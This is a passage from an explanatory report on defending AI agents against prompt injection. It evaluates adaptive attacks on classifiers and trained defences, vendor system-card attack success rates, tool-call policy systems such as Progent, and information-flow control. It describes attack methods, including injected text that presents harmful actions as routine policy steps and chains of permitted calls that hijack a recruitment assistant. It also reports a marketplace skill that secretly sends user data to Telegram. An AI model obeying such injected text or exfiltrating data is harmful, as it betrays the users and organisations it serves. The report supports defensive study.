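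| Protect AI | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. A search for attacks that used no knowledge of MELON still reached a 76% success rate, so keeping the design secret would have given limited protection.

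Many of the successful injected texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the agent could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request does not help when the harmful action appears to be part of that request. A classifier that flagged such texts would also flag many genuine workplace instructions.

Training on known attacks failed because a model can learn to resist the examples in its training set without learning to resist new ones. Image classifiers had the same problem, and Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made them meaningfully robust only when the software searched for new attacks during training. None of the three trained defences in their study withstood a new search for attacks.

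On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favoured the humans because there were hundreds of them against one algorithm, but a provider that relied on the algorithm alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

The figures do not predict results in deployment. The team assumed the attacker had ample computing power and, when attacking classifiers, used the classifier's confidence score as feedback, which a job applicant would not normally see. RPO and Circuit Breakers address jailbreaks by the user, so they are less relevant to hidden text in a CV. The tests also used different benchmarks and models, so PIGuard's 71% does not show that it is the best of the twelve defences. Even so, the near-zero rates in the original papers are poor evidence of how well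 the defences would resist a determined attacker.

### What the defences cost in accuracy and false alarms

A defence can also make the model worse at its job. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured both security and usefulness for five defences. The developers of two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, had tested security mainly with one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. They had judged usefulness by comparing the model's answers with those of an older model, but a poor model can pass that test if the older one is equally poor.

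Jia and colleagues instead combined seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, so that the user asked for one task and the injected text contained instructions for another. Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model are below, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score on ordinary tasks | Hand-written attack | Automated attack | Automated attack adapted to the defence |
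|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The attack scores measure how well the model performed the attacker's task, so lower scores are better. Both defences nearly stopped the hand-written attack. SecAlign also more than halved the success of the strongest attack, but the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by about a quarter. For a CV-ranking tool, that could mean fewer manipulated rankings but many more ordinary mistakes.

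The adapted attack exploited the way a model represents its reserved tokens. The software removes these tokens from the data, but other tokens have similar numerical representations, and the model may respond to them similarly. A database parser doesn't have this weakness because it identifies characters such as quotation marks exactly.

The automated attacks used only 50 combinations of tasks, so the scores are approximate. On a second benchmark of exam questions, the adapted attack scored 0.88 against SecAlign, but that test had only 25 combinations. Adapting an attack can also weaken it. The adapted hand-written attack scored slightly lower against SecAlign than the original, perhaps because the adapted version was about twice as long. If a provider tries only one adaptive attack and it fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

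GPT-4o mini, which is trained to follow a priority order among instructions, performed well on the ordinary tasks, scoring 0.71 and 0.73 on the two benchmarks. But the existing hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it without any adaptation.

The PromptGuard detector caught every contaminated text but also flagged 89% of the clean ones on the first benchmark. If 200 people applied for the Leeds job and two of their CVs contained injections, a detector with those error rates would flag both and about 176 harmless CVs, and recruiters would soon stop looking at its warnings.

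Attention Tracker ranked the texts perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but on the exam questions it missed 69% of the contaminated texts because its alarm threshold was poorly set. After Jia and colleagues adapted their attack to the detector, it missed 66% of contaminated texts on the first benchmark and all of them on the second. Every text it missed also made the model do the attacker's task.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and repeated attempts

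Companies that sell language models use similar training and classifiers, and some publish the results of attacks on their products. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Rival models had rates of up to 92%.

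These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, by the security company Gray Swan. According to the system card, Anthropic's public report on testing the model, people wrote the attacks during a competition and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. One version of the benchmark covers only indirect injection, and another also covers direct injection and jailbreaks. It is unclear which version produced the three figures.

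Narisetty and colleagues attribute these results to tests in coding environments with Shade, an automated attacker from the same company, but the system card gives different results for those tests. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, the attack success rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200.

If each attempt on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding within ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and a 99% chance within a hundred (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The measured rates are lower, so the attempts were not independent.

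The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The expected rates are then about 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which closely match the measurements. Attacks would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios by the fiftieth attempt, and the next fifty attempts would add almost nothing. The real differences between scenarios are probably smaller, but an average can hide a serious risk for one deployer and a small one for another. A provider has to test its own task to find out which risk applies.

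The shortfall does not show that 37% of scenarios are safe, because the attacks came from a fixed collection and were not adapted when they failed. An adaptive attacker might find a text that works where all of these failed, and Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to do better.

### The results for 2026

A model's resistance to injected instructions can vary greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, resisted all attacks in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

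Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows large improvements over Opus 4.8. Both models used extended thinking in the results below. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
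| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are *probes*, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode".

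A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes occurred in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3/129, or about 2.3%, on the success rate per scenario for an attacker who gets ten attempts at each. Using all 1,290 attempts would give a bound of 0.23%, but the ten attempts within a scenario are probably too similar to count separately. Anthropic describes the evaluation as adaptive, with professional red-teamers writing the attacks, but does not specify in the card whether they could revise their attacks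 after seeing auto mode block them.

Auto mode reduced the success rate of browser attacks against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, from 29.7% without safeguards to zero. Mythos 5 had been among the more resistant models in coding, where 0.45% of attacks succeeded, so a deployer could not have predicted its weakness in the browser from its coding results.

The coding attacks may also understate the risk to Opus 5, because Shade, the attacker Anthropic used, had optimised them against earlier models. Small differences in the results mean little. For Mythos 5, attacks succeeded in more coding scenarios with the probes on (11) than with them off (8).

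Results from different system cards are difficult to compare because the attacks change. In computer use, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0% success rate, after which Anthropic promised to develop stronger attacks. The 7.14% rate for Opus 4.8 comes from a later test, so the newer model could be weaker, the attacker could be stronger, or both.

Competitions provide a partly independent check. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. Gray Swan ran the competition, and the paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The developers were therefore involved, but the public could look for weaknesses they had missed.

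A later benchmark from this series has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would imply 38% after 15 independent attempts. The measured rate was only 20.0%, so Sol's weaknesses also seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included some, so the difference in setup would, if anything, have helped the rivals. But the attacks were again a fixed set, and Anthropic published the comparison in which its own model did best.

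Newer competitions come closer to real use. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026 and then organised a three-week public bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. The targets are agents running in software that companies deploy, so participants have to defeat the whole product. Anthropic was still preparing its own bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

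### What these defences are good for

The worst test results may overstate the risk in practice. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can optimise a text against the exact scenario and try many times. Outside these tests, attackers usually do not know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may reveal them.

This describes a lone job applicant well, since she may get only one chance to submit her CV, but it is less accurate for an attack on a widely sold product. An attacker could buy the same recruitment tool, test and refine the text in private, and then send it to every employer that uses the tool. Anthropic notes that a single hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

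Even so, a lower success rate prevents real incidents. Suppose a tool reads 20,000 CVs a year and 1% of them contain an injection, or 200 attempts. At a success rate of 4.7%, about nine would succeed each year. At 0.2%, Opus 5's rate for a single attempt on the newer benchmark, the expected number is 0.4. Both estimates may be too high, because the hidden text in most real CVs is probably weaker than these benchmark attacks. At the 0.2% rate, the provider would still face about a 33% chance of at least one success a year (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). It might accept that risk if the worst outcome were a misplaced CV, but not if one success could leak the whole database.

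Nasr and colleagues also see some value in detectors, which are easy to add and can block unsophisticated attacks. Combining detectors helps less if they tend to miss the same attacks, and Nasr and colleagues still got past several used at once. Anthropic's two layers may be less likely to miss the same attacks, because one inspects incoming text and the other inspects outgoing actions.

A buyer should also ask how much this protection reduces usefulness and adds delay. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, some of which work outside the model, and none combined strong, explainable security with high usefulness and low delay. The prompt-injection section of the Opus 5 card reports a perfect score in the browser but not the rate at which auto mode blocks legitimate actions, and Jia and colleagues would ask for both.

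According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields and has also developed FIDES, which enforces rules outside the model. Only rules enforced outside the model can come with a proof. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that tests with known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds. Dongol instead assumes that the attacker chooses which injected instructions the model obeys and when, and proves what the surrounding software can still prevent.

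## Limiting which tools a model may call, and with what arguments

Hidden text in a CV can do only as much damage as the assistant's tools permit. A *tool-call policy* applies least privilege to those tools. Ordinary software checks the tool name and arguments of each call the model proposes against a list of rules, and runs the call only if the rules permit it. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it works the same way even if the hidden text has misled the model. But an attacker may still be able to misuse calls that the rules permit, or influence whoever writes the rules or approves exceptions.

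### How Progent checks a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check a list's length or match text against a pattern. They can be combined with "and", "or" and "not".

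When the model proposes a call, Progent checks the forbidding rules for that tool first. If any forbidding rule's conditions are met, it blocks the call. Otherwise, if an allowing rule's conditions are met, the call runs unchanged. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, following the old principle of fail-safe defaults.

When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments, so the agent can continue the task. It can also stop the agent or ask the user what to do. In one of the paper's examples, hidden text makes an agent try to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the email, and the agent then posts the summary the user wanted.

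Developers can build Progent into an agent, or users can route an existing agent's traffic through it. Routing is easier, but it misses built-in tools whose calls never leave the agent, so it falls short of complete mediation. Progent also cannot handle agents that work by clicking on a screen. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that clicks produce, because a request shows what the click would do.

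### A policy for the recruitment assistant

Suppose a recruiter has shortlisted two applicants, Khan and Reid, for the Leeds job. She asks the assistant to invite both to interviews in May 2028 and to avoid dates they cannot make. The dates are in their cover letters, so the assistant has to read text that the applicants wrote. In a simplified version of Progent's notation, the policy could be:

```
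allow   read_application    when vacancy == "LEEDS-07"
allow   send_email          when to in ["khan@example.com", "reid@example.com"]
                              and template == "interview-invitation"
                              and date match "^2028-05-[0-3][0-9]$"
                              and attachments.length == 0
forbid  delete_application  when true
```

The email tool fills in a fixed template, so the model supplies a date but not the wording. Without a required pattern for the date, the model could put anything in that field, such as Reid's phone number. The symbols `^` and `$` require the whole value to fit the pattern.

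The assistant first proposes this call:

`send_email(to="khan@example.com", template="interview-invitation", date="2028-05-16", attachments=[])`

No rule forbids emails, and all four conditions of the allowing rule are true, so the invitation goes out.

Now suppose Khan's cover letter contains hidden text that tells the assistant to include Reid's application, and the model obeys:

`send_email(to="khan@example.com", template="interview-invitation", date="2028-05-16", attachments=["reid.pdf"])`

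Khan is a permitted recipient, and the template and date are fine. But the email has one attachment, so the last condition is false. No other rule allows the email, so Progent blocks it. A policy that checked only the tool's name, or only the recipient, would have let Khan read a rival's application.

Progent would block deletions even without the rule against them. The rule protects the records if someone later adds another rule that allows deletions, because forbidding rules take priority.

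### How the policy changes during a task

When the recruiter types her request, the assistant may not yet know the applicants' addresses. Progent therefore lets a language model write an initial policy from the request and the list of tools, and revise it as the task proceeds. The initial policy might let the assistant send the invitation to any address. Once the assistant has looked up the shortlist, the policy-writing model can restrict the recipients to Khan and Reid.

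These policy revisions are risky because the model that proposes them may read hostile text. Progent reduces the risk in two steps. After each tool call, the model first decides whether the policy needs revising, without seeing what the tool returned. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that a revision is needed.

Progent then compares the new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only if

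A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows nothing that P did not. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, does the comparison. It looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the hidden text persuades the model to permit attachments, the solver finds such a call, for example the email to Khan with Reid's application. The change is then an *expansion* and needs approval.

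Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow between approvals. An attacker may still be able to disrupt the task by using hidden text to get the model to remove Reid from the list of recipients. Progent would apply that change without approval because it only narrows the policy, but restoring Reid would require approval.

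### Who writes the rules

Progent lets developers, administrators and users add fixed *generic policies* in an order of priority, with the model's policy for the task coming last. The developer knows the tools but not the tasks that recruiters will set. The supermarket chain's administrators know which actions the chain never wants, and the recruiter knows today's task but will probably not write pattern-matching rules.

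Administrators should use generic policies mainly to forbid calls. If a generic rule allows a call, Progent runs it without consulting the task's policy. An administrator who allows all database reads to avoid interruptions has allowed them in every task, including tasks that don't need them. A task policy can't permit a call that the generic policy forbids, but it decides any call that no generic rule matches. Shi and colleagues' claim that a task policy can never permit more than the generic one therefore holds only for calls that the generic policy forbids.

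Handwritten rules can also be wrong. Progent has tools that check a policy for type errors and overlapping conditions, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still describes writing policies by hand as error-prone. A policy can pass these checks and still allow an email it should block.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which also uses a model to write the policy but never shows that model untrusted text. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has declared trustworthy, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. It writes one policy for the task, with a plain-language reason for each rule. Ordinary software enforces the policy, and the developer can ask the user to approve it before the agent starts.

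In an example from the paper, Alice asks for help with urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send emails from Alice to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject, and forbids deletions because the task involves none. The printed pattern for work addresses matches "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept `eve@work.com.example.net`. This is harmless in the prototype, which only delivers mail between users of one computer, but on the internet it would let the agent email addresses outside work. The stated reason for the rule is that recipients must be on the list of work contacts. That sounds correct, so a user who read only the reason would approve the policy.

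Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that keeping untrusted text from the policy writer also withholds useful information. If a user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the policy writer cannot determine which actions to allow without seeing the email. Progent can let its policy writer read the email, but then relies on someone to judge the resulting requests for more access. Shi and colleagues say that Conseca cannot offer monotonic confinement. This seems unfair, because Conseca's policy stays fixed during a task and so cannot expand.

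### Labels and add-on skills

*Mandatory access control* applies central rules to every program, instead of letting each program or its user decide what access to allow. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Their system, SEAgent, labels tools, agents and databases. A tool's labels describe whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its results are private or come from unverified sources. For the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people checked them.

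A SEAgent rule applies to the path that leads to a call, and can deny the call, allow it or ask the user. One rule denies moderately or highly sensitive write actions after the model has read unverified outside content. Administrators don't have to write a new policy for each request, and a new tool needs only labels. But the rule would probably also stop the recruitment assistant from inviting anyone after reading a cover letter, so the chain would have to add an exception. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule may leave a hole that nobody notices. Progent blocks such calls and produces an error message.

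On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases without protection and in none with SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so the AgentDojo results do not show how much legitimate work the rules would have blocked in the same tests. On one of the other benchmarks, SEAgent wrongly flagged two tasks, which made up 5.13% of those that used three or more tools, and it flagged none of the simpler ones. Both false alarms involved a Wikipedia tool, which the paper suggests labelling as trusted. Since anyone can edit Wikipedia, this would stop the false alarms by letting strangers' text influence sensitive actions.

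*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies least privilege to *skills*, downloadable bundles of instructions and code that an agent uses to perform a task. One real skill tracks a user's working hours. When the user asks only for a graph of the past week, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the user's computer and command history.

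SkillScope counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or the task still succeeds without it. It generates requests that a skill might receive, removes a suspicious action and runs the skill again. It then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it. In tests, this reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56% without preventing any legitimate task.

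Using SkillScope, Wu and colleagues found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. This may be an overestimate. When they tested SkillScope on 100 over-privileged and 100 harmless skills, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. That corresponds to 95 correct detections and six false alarms. If the same error rates applied to the whole collection, the true share would be about 4%, which is still thousands of skills. A deployer can't tell from a skill's description whether the skill is over-privileged.

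| System | What it checks | Who writes the rules | If no rule matches | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool name and arguments | A model, within fixed rules set by people | Blocks the call | AgentDojo attack success down from 39.9% to 1.0% |
| Conseca | Tool name and arguments | A model that sees only trusted context | Blocks the call | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, against 14.0 with no policy |
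| SEAgent | Labels along the path to a call | People | Allows the call | AgentDojo attack success down from 39.14% to 0% |
| SkillScope | Actions inside a skill | Software that analyses and rewrites the skill | Not applicable | Over-privileged actions down 88.56% |

The systems could work together. SkillScope can remove an unnecessary upload from a skill before anyone installs it, but it does not check the calls that a malicious CV triggers later.

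### How well Progent held up

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules that specified which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero.

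In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee of monotonic confinement did not contribute to the 1.0% attack success rate. The rate was low mainly because GPT-4o usually wrote good policies despite the benchmark's attacks. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the initial policy stayed fixed for the whole task, and slightly less than 1.0% of the time when Progent refused every expansion but still applied the narrowing changes. Much of the benefit of updating the policy therefore seems to come from tightening it as the agent learns more.

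Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the policy writer while approving everything. The first was an instruction to allow all tools, the second was a reminder to permit whatever the attack needed, and the third used an automated search for effective texts. Attack success rates rose only slightly. But Progent's developers chose these attacks themselves, and developers of other defences had often reported good results before those defences failed.

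Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe repeated part of the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's four settings, and ran everything three times. In the adaptive attack, the injected text described the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step so that the policy writer would permit it.

| Setting | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
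|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9%; 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5%; 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3%; 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2%; 27.1% |

No attack succeeded in the office setting even without Progent, so including it makes the average attack success rates misleadingly low. In the other two settings, the average attack success rate was about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adaptive attack.

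The adaptive attack may have done worse than the ordinary one because it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one hand-made template, and their study is a small preprint that has not been peer reviewed. LaunchSafe builds security products on the same approach, so it has an interest in the result. The study is a useful independent check on a different model, but it does not show what a skilled attacker could do with an automated search.

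With Progent, the agent in this test also completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Shi and colleagues found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so the small model probably wrote poor policies. A provider that wants to run a cheap model on its own servers may need a better one to write the policies.

### Policies that are too broad or too tight

A policy offers little protection if it allows emails to any address, and it stops the recruiter's task if it omits the shortlist tool. In a small test of Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks with files and emails. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletions, and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed none with a fixed policy that banned all changes, because every task required a change.

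Conseca kept the agent from completing two tasks, about as many as the permissive policy did, but offered more protection. When the researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages to an employee, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to act on urgent emails. Allowing it in that task may be right, but the policy would have allowed it whether the email came from a colleague or an impostor.

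Some of the failures occurred because the policy blocked steps that were harmless but unnecessary. For example, the agent tried to create an empty file before writing a summary, and when the policy blocked this, it failed to find another way. More capable agents may recover better from a refusal.

Open-ended tasks are harder because the agent discovers what it needs only as it works. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, reports that nearly all the defences with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks struggled on it. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a competitor to Progent that also updates its rules, and reports that it is more secure and more useful. On AgentDyn, though, all the defences tested did poorly, including DRIFT, and most of the others blocked too much legitimate work.

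A provider can avoid some of this trouble by dividing the product into narrow tasks. "Send interview invitations for this vacancy" needs a short, predictable list of permitted calls, whereas "deal with my inbox" could require almost any call. A narrow task is less convenient, but people can write its policy in advance and test it.

### Harm through permitted calls

A sequence of permitted calls can be harmful even if each call looks reasonable. Suppose the assistant may correct applicants' contact details and send invitations to the address on file. Hidden text in Khan's letter could get it to replace Reid's address with one that Khan controls and then send Reid's interview invitation there, so Reid never hears about the interview. Both calls comply with the rules, because one edits a contact field and the other emails the address on file.

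Repeated calls cause a similar problem. The conditions in Progent's published rule language apply only to the arguments of the current call, so a rule can limit an email's attachments but not the number of emails. Preventing these attacks requires rules about what happened earlier, such as blocking automatic emails to an address that changed during the same session. SEAgent's rules about paths can express some such restrictions. Tracking where each argument came from would also help, since it would show that Reid's new address came from Khan's letter.

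The assistant can also misuse a permission it needs. To rank applicants, it must be able to record a score from 0 to 100. If hidden text causes it to give Khan 95 instead of 60, the call still uses the correct tool, names the correct applicant and stays within the range. Rules about names and arguments cannot prevent this, because they cannot determine which score Khan deserves.

Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, and removed two AgentDojo tasks in which the attacker tries to make the agent prefer a particular hotel. Progent could not prevent attacks of this kind, but they are close to the main risk in recruitment. The 1.0% figure therefore does not measure how often a hostile CV could change a ranking.

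*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains why stricter permissions would not solve this. If two actions are both authorised, a rule based only on permissions cannot determine which one the user wanted. Choosing between them requires an understanding of the task, which has to come from the user or the model. An attacker can also use authority they already hold, and two people's legitimate access may become harmful when combined.

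The user may also be the attacker. Progent derives the policy from the user's request, which it treats as honest. If a recruiter asks for a colleague's medical records, the policy writer may permit the search. The chain still needs ordinary database permissions for its staff, or a generic rule that forbids the search whatever the recruiter types.

### Asking a person to approve

Designers often have a person approve any action that the rules do not settle. In Progent, only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. When Shi and colleagues simulated a careful reviewer, attack success fell to zero. However, they assumed that this reviewer would never grant unrestricted use of a sensitive tool and would always reject a malicious address, so the result shows what perfect review could achieve rather than how real people behave.

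If a company's assistants made 1,000 policy updates a week on similar tasks and 6% needed approval, its recruiters would get about 60 requests a week and might easily miss one that resulted from hidden text.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents worked with users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" to avoid answering hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. Some reports had both problems. Incident reports cannot show how often people approve harmful actions, because people don't usually report the prompts that worked.

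An "always allow" button reduces the number of prompts but gradually widens access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this trade-off between fatigue and security across the approval systems it surveyed. Adjusting the number of prompts to the estimated risk is claimed to avoid the trade-off, but no commercial product in the survey did this, and most prompts in commercial products showed only the raw command. SEAgent's "always allow" option creates a permanent exception for the exact path that the user approved. This is narrower than trusting a whole tool, but a later attack may follow the same path.

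Approval prompts would be better if they described the consequences of the call. A recruiter learns almost nothing from "Allow send_email?" but would easily spot the problem in "Send Reid's application to Khan, a rival applicant?" Ordinary software should write the prompt from the call's arguments, because a model fooled by hidden text may describe the action misleadingly. In the case of the changed address, the prompt would also have to mention the earlier edit, because the invitation looks harmless on its own.

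Researchers have begun to test such designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens. Two contain the same facts, but one lists past actions by time and the other connects them to the consequence of the proposed action. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving each action, letting the assistant decide when to ask, and setting standing rules in advance. The researchers asked participants to answer carefully, then had them supervise 18 actions in about 15 minutes. Experiments this short can show which screen people understand best, but not how carefully they would read it after months of routine approvals.

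## Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

A tool-call policy can restrict interview invitations to the addresses on file, but it can't detect that hidden text in one applicant's letter has already changed a rival's address. *Information-flow control* can detect this because software labels each piece of data with its origin and the people who may see it, and updates the labels as an agent copies, combines or summarises the data. Before the agent acts, the software checks the labels of the data the action is based on. In published tests this has stopped nearly every attack, though it has often kept agents from finishing many of their tasks. It protects only actions, so hidden text in a CV may still distort the ranking.

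### Labels and how they combine

Each value has an *integrity* label, which shows how far the system can trust it, and a *confidentiality* label, which shows who may see it. In the simplest version, a value is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A value derived from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and secret if any of them is secret.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also describe more detailed labels that list people. Let W(x) be the set of people who could have written x, and R(x) the set of people who may read it. A value z that combines x and y then gets the labels

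W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

When data from several sources is combined, the result keeps every possible writer of those sources but only the readers permitted to see all of them. For example, Khan and the recruiters may read Khan's application, while Reid and the recruiters may read Reid's. A summary of both could reflect text by either applicant, and only the recruiters may read it.

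The software uses the labels to enforce two rules:

- The *trusted-action* rule allows an action with real consequences, such as deleting a record, only if trusted data led to it.
- The *permitted-flow* rule allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

The permitted-flow rule limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent the injection itself. Hidden text in Khan's letter could still make the agent send Khan fifty copies of Khan's own application. A provider can also use the trusted-action rule alone. A recruiter can then deliberately send an application to a store manager who is not on the list of readers.

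The trusted-action rule follows an integrity model that Kenneth Biba developed in the 1970s. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, a program drops to the integrity level of any lower-level data it reads, and it may not write to anything above its own level. An agent that reads a stranger's text therefore drops to a lower level, and a consequential tool call then counts as writing to a higher one. Giving a model's output the lowest trust level of anything the model has read applies the same idea. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that an earlier system, LOMAC, applied Biba's rule to ordinary computers and ran into the same conflict between security and usefulness.

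The conflict is severe for ordinary agents because they put everything they read into one context, so a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. When Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary GPT-4o agent in a simulated Slack workspace, it completed 93% of tasks without label checks and 20% with them. Newer designs therefore try to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions.

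### From two models to a program

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A *privileged* model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is handled by a *quarantined* model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model refers to them only by name. For example, the privileged model can call a tool to send a message to `$ADDRESS`, and the software fills in the address when it runs the call.

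*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including this one. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
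| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the system then combines with the others | Change the answer about its own document |
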